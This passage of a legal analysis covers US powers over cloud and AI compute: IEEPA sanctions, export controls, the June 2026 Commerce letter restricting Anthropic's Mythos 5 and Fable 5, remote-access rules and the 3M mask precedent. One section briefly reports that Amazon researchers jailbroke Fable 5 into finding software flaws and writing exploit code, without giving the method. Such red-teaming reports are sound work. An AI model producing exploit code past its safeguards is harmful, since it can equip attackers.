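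The court prepared for this by backing up its evidence. In October 2025 it confirmed that it was replacing Microsoft Office with OpenDesk, open-source software from a company the German government owns. The Dutch government, as the court's host, has also tried to discourage the court's suppliers from cutting off more than the sanctions require. That may help with a nervous supplier, but not against an order covering the whole court.

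According to Chavez, Microsoft has promised European customers that it will challenge any order to suspend its European operations, and it keeps a copy of its code in Switzerland that European partners could use if it had to stop. Milward told the British committee about Azure Local, a version of Microsoft's cloud that can run some kinds of work while disconnected for a period. These measures would give a court time to move its evidence.

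### How the emergency powers act works

The United States imposed the ICC sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977. The U.S. Supreme Court describes the act's main provisions in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), its ruling on President Trump's tariffs.

Before using the act, a president must identify an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to American security, foreign policy or the economy that comes mainly from outside the United States, and declare a national emergency over it. Presidents have found this easy, and dozens of IEEPA emergencies are in force, including the first, declared in 1979 over the Iranian hostage crisis. In the tariff case, the government argued that courts cannot review such a declaration. Congress can end an emergency only by passing a law, which the president can veto.

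Once the emergency exists, the president may investigate many kinds of dealings with property, including holding, use, transfer, import and export. The president may also block these dealings during an investigation and "regulate, direct and compel, nullify, void, prevent or prohibit" them. The powers cover only property in which a foreign country or foreign national has "any interest", and OFAC counts indirect interests. The person or the property must also be subject to American jurisdiction.

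The bank's storage contract and files at the Malaysian data center are property in which a foreigner has an interest, and the American parent company is a person subject to American jurisdiction. That is enough for the United States to forbid the parent to serve the bank, even if the bank and the machines are outside the United States.

The usual measure is blocking, also called freezing. The government lists a person, and Americans then need a license to deal with that person's property or provide services to the person, who still owns the property. For a cloud customer, this could be worse than a closed account, because if the bank's stored files count as its property, the parent might need a license to give them back.

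Breaking an order can lead to a civil penalty of up to twice the value of the transaction, even if the company didn't know it was doing so. A willful violation is a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine, the same maximums as under the Iran rules. Keeping a sanctioned customer therefore risks heavy penalties for the sake of one account, and many companies cut off more than they have to.

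Congress exempted some things from these powers:

- personal communications that don't transfer anything of value;
- most donations of food, clothing and medicine;
- information and informational materials, such as books and films;
- transactions ordinarily incident to travel.

In 2020 a federal judge in Washington blocked the Commerce Department's first attempt to ban TikTok, which included a ban on hosting the app's data, because it probably violated these exemptions for personal communications and informational materials. The exemptions would protect Khan or the Malaysian bank less, because a paid email or storage service involves something of value. OFAC has also issued special licenses to let Americans sell internet services to people in Iran, which suggests that it does not consider such sales exempt. Renting chips to train a model looks even less like a personal message.

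### When sanctions bind a subsidiary

The ICC order uses the ordinary definition of a United States person, so it binds an American company's foreign branches but not its foreign subsidiaries, which the Cuba and Iran rules do bind. IEEPA doesn't contain that definition, only the phrase "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States". A president could therefore write an order that bound foreign subsidiaries directly, as the Cuba rules do under an older statute with the same phrase. The courts would then have to decide whether the phrase in IEEPA covers foreign subsidiaries, and host states would probably protest, as they have before.

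The broader definition often isn't necessary, because IEEPA also penalizes anyone who causes another person to violate an order, and that can include a foreign company. In 2017 CSE TransTel, a Singapore company, and its parent agreed to pay OFAC about $12 million. CSE TransTel had paid suppliers in US dollars for work in Iran, and the payments had passed through American banks that could not lawfully handle them.

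The Malaysian subsidiary could face similar legal trouble if it sold computing time to a sanctioned customer and the parent's engineers in Seattle set up the account, because the subsidiary might then have caused the engineers to violate the sanctions. It could avoid this only by serving the customer entirely with its own staff and systems, which few cloud companies' subsidiaries could do.

### Could the president redirect the chips?

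The ICC case concerned an order to stop providing a service. It is less clear whether IEEPA could support an order requiring an American operator to take chips from a foreign tenant and run the US government's work on them.

The government could argue from IEEPA's wording that the president can direct the use of the chips rented by the AI developer in Malaysia. The law lets the president "direct and compel" the "use" of property in which a foreigner has an interest, and the developer has an interest in the chips it rents. IEEPA's list of powers does not specify who must benefit from the use.

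The president may use IEEPA only to deal with the threat behind the declared emergency. Wanting more computing power isn't a foreign threat, although a president could try to present a rival country's progress in AI as one.

The need for a foreign interest also complicates such an order. If the data center is a branch of the American company, the chips are American property and the foreign tenant has only a temporary right to use them. The government could forbid the tenant to use them, but the foreign interest that justified the order would end when the tenant left. If the Malaysian subsidiary owns the chips, the foreign interest is plain because the owner is a foreign company. But the government then has a weaker claim to jurisdiction and would have to direct its order at the parent and its engineers.

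### The Iranian deposits

The United States has used IEEPA to compel an American company to take action abroad, not just to stop doing something. In November 1979, ten days after Iranian students took hostages at the American embassy in Tehran, President Carter froze the Iranian government's assets. The order covered dollar deposits in the overseas branches of American banks, many of them in London. Iran's central bank sued in London for its money, but the dispute ended before the English courts decided it. An English court later ruled against an American bank over a similar freeze of Libyan deposits.

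The United States and Iran settled in January 1981, with Algeria as the go-between. Carter then issued orders that, in the statute's own words, "directed and compelled" the banks to transfer the frozen deposits. Nearly $8 billion moved to an account at the Bank of England, about $5.5 billion of it from overseas branches, and Iran released the hostages the same day. Much of the money went to repay loans that American banks had made to Iran.

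The transfer of Iran's deposits is the best precedent for compelling an American company's foreign branch to act, but it is weak support for redirecting a data center. Iran owned the money and had agreed to the transfer, Britain helped carry it out, and nobody with a claim to the deposits was resisting. The banks also only had to pay out the deposits, which they would owe any depositor. An operator ordered to redirect a data center would have to work for a new customer, against the wishes of the tenant and perhaps of Malaysia.

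A closer parallel would be an order to move a sanctioned tenant's model weights to an account the government chose, because the weights are the tenant's property and moving them is a "transfer". The order would still go further than the Iranian one, because the tenant would not have agreed to it. The government would also have to overcome the exemption for informational materials, and without a further power it could hold the weights but not own them.

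Dames & Moore, an engineering firm, was among the American companies that challenged the Iranian settlement. It claimed about $3.4 million for work it had done for Iran's atomic energy agency and had obtained court orders against Iranian assets in the United States. Carter canceled those orders so that the assets could leave the country. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Supreme Court held that IEEPA allowed the president to cancel the court orders and compel the transfer. The settlement also suspended the company's lawsuit. The Court found nothing in IEEPA that authorized the suspension, but upheld it because Congress had long accepted presidents settling claims against foreign governments.

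A president who wanted to redirect chips would cite the first holding. But the Court deliberately limited its 1981 decision to the facts before it, and in 2026 it called the case "exceedingly narrow". The second holding would be hard to use because presidents have no comparable history of making cloud companies work for the government.

### The tariff ruling

In 2025 President Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and the trade deficit and used IEEPA to put tariffs on goods from nearly every country. The rate on most Chinese goods reached 145%. On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs.

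The government had relied on IEEPA's power to "regulate" imports. The six justices in the majority answered that IEEPA does not mention tariffs or duties, that Congress grants the power to tax separately and explicitly, and that the government could not name any other statute in which "regulate" includes taxing. They added that no earlier president had found a power to impose tariffs in IEEPA in the half century since Congress passed it.

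The ruling did not limit ordinary sanctions. The majority cited blocking imports and prohibiting transactions as examples of what the act allows, and Justice Gorsuch noted in a separate opinion that the president may stop imports altogether. An order like the one against Khan therefore has the same legal basis as before.

The ruling's effect on a redirection order is harder to judge. The majority treated each of the nine verbs as authorizing a distinct action, and wrote that if "regulate" were as broad as the dissent claimed, the other eight would be "wasted ink". That helps the government a little, because the text includes "direct" and "compel", which must mean something, but doesn't mention tariffs. But the majority described the verbs as ways of "sanctioning foreign actors or controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce", and making an American company run the Pentagon's programs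 fits that description badly.

Three of the six, Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett, also relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires a president who claims an extraordinary power to show that Congress clearly granted it. They saw the lack of precedent as a warning sign and refused to make an exception for emergencies or foreign affairs. The other three thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough. An order about one data center might be too small to raise a major question, but an order covering every American operator abroad could well raise one. No president appears to have used IEEPA to issue either kind of order.

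A company that expected to win in court might still have to obey for a long time. Lower courts ruled against the tariffs in 2025 but paused their own decisions, so the tariffs stayed in force until the Supreme Court ruled (Congressional Research Service, 2026). That ruling came about a year after the first tariffs, enough time to finish many training runs.

### Taking property in wartime

Blocking property does not change who owns it. One clause of IEEPA, which Congress added after the attacks of September 11, 2001, lets the United States take ownership. When the country is engaged in armed hostilities or has been attacked, the president may confiscate the property of a foreign person, organization or country that planned, authorized, aided or took part in the hostilities or attack. President Bush used this clause in 2003 to confiscate about $1.7 billion in frozen Iraqi government money held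 by American banks.

This clause allows the government to use confiscated property for the benefit of the United States, which weakens the argument that the president can redirect chips in peacetime. If the president could already "direct and compel" the "use" of foreign property for the government's own purposes, Congress would have had less reason to write a separate clause and limit it to enemies in a conflict.

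The Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, IEEPA's predecessor, is broader. Presidents came to use it for emergencies that had little to do with war. In 1977 Congress restricted it to wartime and passed IEEPA for other emergencies, though the Cuban embargo continues under the old act. The act lets the president take over the property of any foreign country or national, even a friendly one, and have it used in the interest of the United States, but only during a declared war, and Congress last declared one in 1942.

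Neither power plainly covers equipment that an American company owns, because both are about taking foreign property. In the Malaysian example, a Malaysian company owns the chips, so the confiscation clause would apply only if that company had helped to attack the United States. The 1917 act fits better, since its wording would cover a friendly foreign owner in a declared war. But a court would have to find that chips in Malaysia were subject to American jurisdiction, and American officials could not go there to collect them. The 1917 act also lets a president "direct and compel" the use of property with a foreign interest, so a wartime order to the American parent would raise much the same question as a peacetime order under IEEPA.

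### Making cloud companies identify foreign customers

A provider can cut off a sanctioned customer only if it knows who the customer is. Banks have to check their customers' identities, but many cloud companies ask for little more than an email address and a working payment card. In January 2021, on his last full day in office, President Trump used IEEPA to order the Commerce Department to write rules requiring American cloud providers to verify their foreign customers' identities. The emergency he cited was cyberattacks from abroad, which hackers often launch from rented American servers.

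The department published a proposal in January 2024. Providers would have had to:

- collect each foreign customer's name, address, payment details, contact details and internet addresses, and verify the customer's identity;
- make sure that foreign companies reselling their services did the same;
- report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

The department could also have told providers to restrict or refuse accounts for particular foreigners or for customers in particular countries. If the Malaysian subsidiary resold its parent's cloud service, it would have had to identify the bank and the AI developer, and the parent would have had to make sure it did.

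The duty to report AI training came from President Biden's 2023 order on artificial intelligence, which Trump revoked on his first day back in office in January 2025. The 2021 order did not depend on Biden's, but the Commerce Department appears never to have finalized the rest of the proposal. Providers still have to avoid sanctioned customers, and for now they largely decide how carefully to check.

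If the department finished the rule, its legal basis would probably be sound. IEEPA lets the president "investigate" and "regulate" dealings with foreigners' property, and recording who rents a server is much closer to those words than a tariff or an order to run the government's programs is.

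## The June 2026 order to Anthropic and export controls

On June 12, 2026, US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter to Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude AI models. The letter required Anthropic to get a government license before letting any foreigner use its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Within hours, Anthropic had switched off both models for everyone. Lutnick relied on export-control law, which let him cut off foreign customers without putting any of them on a sanctions list.

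### From the letter to the reversal

Anthropic had released the models three days earlier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both are versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners who use it to defend computer systems.

Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* quotes the letter, which Bloomberg obtained. Anthropic needed a license to export, reexport or transfer the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". A reexport goes from one foreign country to another, and a transfer happens within one foreign country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that "foreign person" covers anyone who is not a citizen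 or lawful resident of the United States, and any company not incorporated there. The order therefore applied to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

Lutnick's stated reason was that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He did not explain how. That evening, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the letter had arrived at 5:21 p.m. and named a different concern, a "jailbreak", or way around a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells access to its models, had prompted Fable 5 to find software flaws and, in one case, to write code exploiting one.

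The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that every model it tried could write the same exploit code, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic ran this test itself, but the government published no evidence to the contrary. The administration was in a separate dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models, which makes the administration's motives harder to judge.

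Anthropic cut off Americans, which the letter did not require, because the order took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. A provider that had already verified its customers could have complied by cutting off fewer users. The customer-identification rule that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 but never finalized would have made that easier.

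The government reversed the order in two steps. On June 26 Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30 he withdrew the remaining controls, and service returned the next day. Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on protocols for future models, and to report malicious activity, according to a letter seen by Reuters and described by DW. Lutnick kept the option to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

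### Users of servers outside the United States

The cutoff also applied to data centers abroad. Two days before it, Amazon's cloud service listed Fable 5 in Northern Virginia and in a Swedish region, according to *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) by Classmethod, a Japanese cloud consultancy. On June 12 Amazon announced that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access "for all users in all regions", according to the notice preserved in *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) on the outage-tracking site IsDown. When service resumed, Classmethod found the model listed in three American regions, Ireland and Japan.

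These listings show that customers who connected through Sweden lost the model along with those who connected through Virginia. They don't prove that Anthropic's model weights were ever in Sweden, because a listing shows where customers can connect, and the machines that process their requests may be elsewhere.

The letter's wording would have led to the same result even if Anthropic had been able to sort its users. A Malaysian student in Ohio needed a license because she was a foreign person, and the Malaysian bank needed one whether it used a server in Virginia or in Malaysia. An American working in Malaysia probably needed one too, because the letter covered every destination. If Anthropic had already stored a copy of the weights on the Malaysian site, the letter would not have required the company to delete it, but no foreigner could have used it.

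### What the Export Control Reform Act covers

Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act in August 2018, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers it through the Export Administration Regulations. According to the bureau's notice about another rule, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), the bureau may regulate exports, reexports and in-country transfers of "items subject to U.S. jurisdiction" and keep lists of foreign persons and end uses that threaten American security. An item can be a physical product, software or technical information.

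The regulations can require a license on any of four grounds:

- the item, such as a chip above a certain level of performance;
- the destination country;
- the end use, such as making nuclear weapons;
- the user, such as a company on the bureau's Entity List.

The Commerce Department can base a license requirement on both where chips are going and where the operator's parent company has its headquarters. Under the rules it adopted in October 2023, a supplier could send advanced AI chips to a data center in Malaysia without a license if the operator's parent was American, but needed a license if the parent had its headquarters in China.

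An Entity List entry normally covers only the company it names, not its subsidiaries. On September 30, 2025, the bureau's Affiliates Rule extended the restrictions to any foreign company at least half owned by listed firms. A Malaysian operator half owned by a listed Chinese firm would have needed licenses for ordinary American servers and spare parts as well as for advanced chips. Six weeks later, Commerce suspended the rule for a year as part of a trade truce with China. The suspension and the truce now both run until January 10, 2027, according to Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Until January 2027* (2026). Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) notes that the rule will then return unless Commerce acts.

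### Private letters to one company

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter, which Commerce uses to tell a company that it needs a license for particular transactions. Commerce can send one without publishing it or asking for public comment first. It has often used these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and public rules often follow them, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, received some in 2025, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026).

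Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee in July that the order to Anthropic had not gone through interagency review. The State, Defense and Energy departments review license applications, but he said a letter did not need their formal approval, as S&P Global (2026) reports.

One of the two legal grounds Lutnick cited was a regulation that lets Commerce require a license when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. That risk doesn't seem to justify a license requirement for a hospital in Canada. The law firm Mayer Brown's analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), calls the use of this provision for a worldwide ban "without precedent".

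The other ground was the 2018 act's section on emerging technologies essential to national security. That section allows temporary controls, and an export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used it before. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress asked Lutnick whether he had followed the section's interagency and public-notice process.

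On June 23 Legion, a litigation-technology startup that used Fable 5, sued the government in Washington (The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model*, 2026). Legion argued that the order went beyond the 2018 act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, so a judge had little left to cancel. Such suits are difficult anyway, because Congress exempted decisions under the act from the usual rules for court review of agencies. A challenger has to show that Commerce exceeded its authority or violated the Constitution.

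### Whether using a model is exporting it

Rozenshtein, a law professor, separates three things an export control on AI might cover: the weights, particular outputs, and access to the running model. Weights fit the law best because they are the technology itself. But Anthropic's customers never receive them, so a control on weights alone would have affected only the foreign employees who handle them.

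Some outputs could also qualify as "technology", which the regulations define as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Instructions for a cyberattack might meet that definition. This would support blocking dangerous answers, but it would be a weaker basis for denying foreigners ordinary help, such as with a cover letter.

The part of the order about access was the largest and has the weakest legal support. The regulations treat a "release" of controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review points out that someone who types a question into Fable 5 sees neither the weights nor the source code. In 2016 the bureau wrote that potential access to technology is not a release.

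The government could reply that a determined customer can extract much of a model's knowledge through distillation, which means training another model on an enormous number of its answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing this. But the Harvard Law Review compares distillation to reconstructing a program's source code from its object code, the version that computers run, which is also possible but laborious. The regulations expressly exclude object code from the deemed-export rule.

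Rozenshtein called the legal basis plausible, while Harvard Law Review called it "novel and uncertain". Timing may explain part of the difference. Rozenshtein published on June 15, a day before Bloomberg released the letter, and had to guess which provisions Lutnick had used. The letter's text made it much clearer that a rule about military intelligence in a few countries did not match a ban on every foreigner.

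Despite these doubts, Anthropic obeyed the order the same evening, while objecting publicly, because Lutnick had threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". Kessler later told Congress that AI companies now know the bureau has tools to limit their models if they do not cooperate with the administration's voluntary review of new models.

### Chips made abroad with American technology

Most advanced AI chips come from factories in Taiwan and could go straight to Malaysia without passing through the United States. American law still covers them under the foreign direct product rule. The rule applies to an item made abroad if its maker used certain American technology or software to produce it, or made it in a plant whose essential equipment came from such technology. The item must also be going to a destination or user that the rule covers. The seller then needs an American license, even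 if neither the seller nor the buyer is American.

Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American design software or machinery, so the rule covers almost all advanced chips. Commerce applied a version of it to Huawei in 2020 and wrote another in October 2022 for advanced computing chips going to China. In 2023 the hard drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling millions of foreign-made drives to Huawei without licenses.

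In May 2025 the bureau applied the same reasoning to Chinese chips. It warned that Huawei's Ascend AI chips had probably been made in violation of American rules and that using them risked a violation too, because the regulations forbid anyone to knowingly use an item made in violation of them. The United States would therefore claim authority over the Malaysian data center's equipment even if its parent company and chips were Chinese. China's commerce ministry responded that anyone who helped carry out the American guidance might be breaking Chinese law.

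There is a reasonable argument that the rule goes beyond the statute. The 2018 act covers items "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States" but does not specify when a foreign-made product meets that description, so Commerce has largely set the limits of its own authority. A Taiwanese company's sale to a Malaysian one involves no American party and takes place outside the United States. A court applying the presumption against extraterritoriality might want clearer words from Congress. Since a 2024 Supreme Court ruling, judges also no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law.

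The government answers that the act expressly covers reexports and in-country transfers "whether by United States persons or by foreign persons", which is an unusually clear sign that Congress meant it to apply abroad. Commerce had also used a foreign direct product rule for decades before Congress passed the act, and Congress kept the existing regulations in force. This is a good answer for the rule as it stood in 2018, but a weaker one for the much broader versions of 2020 and 2022, which Congress could not have had in mind.

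The European Community raised the objection under international law in 1982, when President Reagan tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline with equipment they had made using American technology. It argued that goods and technology have no nationality, so the United States could not use their origin to claim authority over whoever held them. Reagan lifted the measures within months.

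The American case relies on the principle that a state may act against foreign conduct that threatens its security, and on the fact that companies buying American tools know the conditions. The United States usually punishes violators by refusing to supply them, and no general rule of international law obliges a country to sell its technology. This is a better defense of cutting a company off than of fining a foreign company for a sale between two other countries.

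### Americans who work for foreign operators

Commerce can also regulate what Americans do, even when no American product is involved. The 2018 act covers "activities of United States persons, wherever located", if they relate to weapons of mass destruction or foreign military intelligence. "United States persons" covers much the same people and companies here as in most sanctions programs.

Commerce used this power in October 2022 to stop Americans from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips. American engineers left their jobs in China, and ASML, a Dutch company that makes chipmaking machines, told its American staff to stop serving customers there. The factories kept their machines but lost people who knew how to maintain them.

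If a tenant at the Malaysian data center wanted to train a model for China's military intelligence, the American parent's engineers in Seattle could not lawfully help, regardless of who made the chips. An American technician at a Chinese-owned site would also have to refuse. This restriction would not apply to a Malaysian technician at the same site, though the rules on the chips might still apply to his employer.

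### Licenses for chips already abroad

Commerce can attach conditions to a license, such as limits on who can use the chips, reporting requirements, or inspections. Microsoft announced in November 2025 that it had received licenses to ship chips to the United Arab Emirates. Together, the chips had the computing power of about 60,000 Nvidia A100s, an older AI chip. Microsoft needed the licenses even though the chips were for its own data centers, because the Emirates was a controlled destination.

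The regulations define an in-country transfer as a change in an item's end use or end user within one foreign country. The chips therefore stay under American rules after they arrive. If Commerce had licensed a shipment to the Malaysian site for commercial cloud services, the operator could need a new license to sell the chips to a neighboring company or to use them for weapons research, even if the chips never moved.

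Commerce can revoke a license "in whole or in part, without notice", according to the current rules as quoted by Chavez. Revocation mainly stops future shipments. In May 2024 Commerce revoked some of Intel's and Qualcomm's licenses to sell chips to Huawei. This stopped further deliveries under those licenses but did not disable the laptops and phones that already contained the companies' chips.

The same would apply to a data center. Revocation does not make an earlier lawful delivery illegal, and it does not by itself require the operator to turn off installed machines. Commerce also could not turn off Nvidia's chips remotely if, as the company said in August 2025, they contain no remote kill switch.

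The operator would be in a much worse legal position if it had broken a condition of the license, for example by letting a forbidden tenant use the chips. The regulations prohibit anyone from using, moving or servicing an item when they know a violation has occurred or is about to occur in connection with it. An American parent that learned of the violation would probably have to stop running those machines. So Commerce has its best legal route to a shutdown when someone has already broken the rules.

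Even without a violation, Commerce can let a facility decline by refusing parts, upgrades and technical help. In August 2025 it withdrew the standing permission that let the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix bring American equipment into their factories in China. It said it would license what they needed to keep the existing plants running, but not to expand or modernize them. The Malaysian operator could face similar restrictions. Its chips would keep working, but it would have to replace failed ones from a shrinking stock while its competitors bought newer models.

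Software is harder to withhold because the regulations generally do not cover programs that anyone can obtain freely. This exclusion does not apply to paid support and updates available only to customers. After the United States restricted sales to Huawei, it licensed some transactions so that existing networks could keep running, which Chavez cites as an example of official discretion.

### Renting computing time

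The chip controls were written for physical shipments, so a Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips could rent time on them from a data center in Malaysia. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau told companies that letting someone use software over the internet, without giving them the technology or source code, was not an export. Mayer Brown writes that companies have relied on these opinions ever since. The opinions were still on the bureau's website when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic.

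The Biden administration tried a broader approach in January 2025 with its AI Diffusion Rule, which required licenses to export advanced chips to most of the world, capped how many chips many countries could buy, and put the weights of the most advanced unpublished models on the control list. It also extended the foreign direct product rule to weights, so a powerful model that a company trained in Malaysia on American chips could have needed an American license to leave the country. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

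On the day of that announcement, the bureau issued a policy statement on chips used to train AI models. Relying on existing rules about end uses, the bureau warned that a supplier, a cloud company or an American who assisted might need a license if they knew that a company with headquarters in China would use the chips to train a model for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The warning did not cover a Chinese company that rented the Malaysian chips to train a shopping assistant.

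In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the bureau control remote access to items under its authority. The bill was still pending in Congress at the end of June. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both read it as a sign that lawmakers thought the bureau lacked this power. Their reading counts against the theory behind the Anthropic order.

Without waiting for the bill, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced an interim final rule on November 15 in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The rule is meant to stop companies from getting around the chip controls by renting computing power in third countries. The bureau said the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed the work and written the rule. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote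 Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) describes the rule as covering "certain foreign data center activities", so the rule doesn't seem to treat every foreign rental as an export.

This narrows the gap that the Malaysian operator could have used, but a tenant or operator could still challenge the rule. If Commerce argues that renting out a chip is exporting it, the three advisory opinions and the unfinished bill weaken its case. Commerce would have a stronger case if it treated the chip as the controlled item and the tenant's work as the chip's end use, because the 2018 act mentions end uses directly.

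### Forbidding work and ordering it

The 2018 act lets Commerce forbid a shipment, require a license, set conditions, inspect records and punish violations. It does not let Commerce order a company to supply a customer or run a program.

A government can use its power to forbid a company's activities to bargain for the company's help. When Anthropic announced the end of the controls, it also promised to give the government expanded early access to powerful models before release, to set up teams for shared government priorities, and to provide "a significant compute allocation to support government testing and research". It said some of this work was already under way and some was newly proposed. The conditions that Reuters reported from Lutnick's letter do not mention computing power, so the government may not have demanded it, but Anthropic offered it while officials could still switch off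 its best models.

Commerce could make the same kind of bargain over a data center abroad. It could refuse to license new chips for the Malaysian site unless the operator reserved some of them for American users. The operator could decline and keep the chips it already had, but it would probably accept if it needed the next generation of chips to stay in business. Malaysian companies would then have less computing power available to them, without any order from the United States.

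## 3M's masks and the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the American government order a company to work for it and to put that work ahead of other customers' orders. In April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the Trump administration used the act on 3M, an American manufacturer of N95 respirators, which are masks that filter out most airborne particles. 3M made them in the United States, China, Singapore and other countries. This is the nearest precedent for redirecting what an American firm produces abroad.

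### What the White House ordered and what it only asked for

President Trump signed the order on April 2, according to the White House's *Memorandum on an Order Under the Defense Production Act of 1950* (2020). In the White House's archived *Order Under the Defense Production Act Regarding 3M Company*, he told the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to acquire N95 masks "from any appropriate subsidiary or affiliate of 3M Company" and let FEMA's head decide how many.

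The words "subsidiary or affiliate" could cover 3M's foreign companies. But the order does not mention exports or any country, and FEMA had to carry it out "consistent with applicable law", so the order could not extend the act beyond the limits Congress had set.

In a statement the next day, 3M (2020) said it looked forward to complying with the order, which required it to put FEMA's purchases first. The company said officials had separately asked it over the previous weekend to import more respirators from its plants overseas, which it was already doing, and to stop exporting American-made respirators to Canada and Latin America. The export request was not in the memorandum, as JURIST's *3M responds to Trump demand to stop shipping respirators to Canada* (2020) notes. But Trump said he had used the act to ban exports, according to Sink and Fabian's *Trump says 3M will produce 55.5 million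 masks per month* (2020).

The request most relevant to data centers is also the least well documented. The Financial Times reported that the White House had tried to make 3M send 10 million N95s from its Singapore plant to the United States, according to Mothership's *FT* (2020). The report relied on an unnamed source with "direct knowledge of the matter", who said 3M had resisted because the masks protected medical workers in Asia. 3M's statement did not mention Singapore. Filling the request would have taken more than a month of the plant's production, which averaged 9 million respirators a month even after more than doubling, according to 3M's *New global safety measures help protect workers, business continuity*.

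| What the government wanted | How it sought it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Priority for FEMA's purchases | Order under the act | 3M agreed to comply |
| More imports from 3M's foreign plants | Request | 3M agreed |
| An end to exports to Canada and Latin America | Request | 3M objected and kept exporting |
| 10 million N95s from Singapore | Reported request | 3M reportedly refused |

3M had two objections to the request that it stop exporting masks to Canada and Latin America. It was a critical supplier there, so stopping would harm health workers. It also expected other countries to retaliate by keeping their own masks, which would leave the United States with fewer. The BBC's *US 'wants 3M to end mask exports to Canada and Latin America'* reports that 3M made only about a third of its roughly 100 million N95s a month in the United States, which made the second objection strong. Justin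 Trudeau, Canada's prime minister, said that thousands of nurses from Windsor, Ontario, worked in Detroit every day.

### China's hold on the Shanghai plant

China had already shown how much control a host state can have over a foreign company's factory. In February 2020 Peter Navarro, Trump's trade adviser, claimed that China had decided to "nationalize effectively 3M, our company". The New York Times' *The World Needs Masks. China Makes Them, but Has Been Hoarding Them* (2020) reported that China had claimed its mask factories' output for itself and was also buying masks abroad.

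"Nationalize" was an exaggeration, because 3M still owned its Shanghai plant. 3M replied that it had sold most of the plant's masks within China even before the outbreak, but it would not comment on when exports might resume. The Chinese government said it had never issued a regulation banning mask exports. But an executive at Medicom, a Canadian company that made three million masks a day in Shanghai, said exports were "still not authorized". If both statements were accurate, China was blocking exports without a published rule, which would have left companies with little to challenge in court.

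By early April China had relaxed its hold, and 3M announced that it had "secured approval from China" to send 10 million N95s to the United States. An American company therefore needed China's permission to ship its own products to the United States, even though the US government wanted them urgently.

### The deal

On April 6, four days after the order, 3M and the administration announced a plan to import 166.5 million respirators over three months, mainly from 3M's plant in China (3M, 2020). The administration promised to work on removing export and regulatory obstacles, and the plan let 3M continue supplying Canada and Latin America. Trump said that day that the dispute had ended "very happily."

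The plan came to 55.5 million respirators a month. Based on the BBC's figures, that was most of what 3M was then making outside the United States, although the company was adding capacity. Other customers had to wait. A source close to 3M told the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, that the China plant would have less to sell locally from April to June because it was focusing on American orders, according to The Financial Express' *China's 3M mask plant in full swing to fulfill US orders* (2020).

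3M later described these imports as more than a voluntary deal. Its page about the act, *US Public Policy*, lists 228.4 million respirators from its Asia-Pacific plants under "Rated Orders", meaning government contracts that carry a legal priority. 3M says it finished delivering them to FEMA in October 2020. If this listing is accurate, the United States used the act to obtain goods from an American company's foreign plants. The figure covers the whole region, so it does not show whether any of the respirators came from Singapore.

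The masks are an imperfect parallel for a data center. China could stop a shipment at the port, but the results of a computing job leave Malaysia over a cable, with no physical goods for customs officers to hold. The company and the host state also both consented to the redirection, so the case did not show whether the act could have forced it.

### What Title I lets the president do

The act's powers of compulsion are in its Title I, which the U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders* reproduces. The president may:

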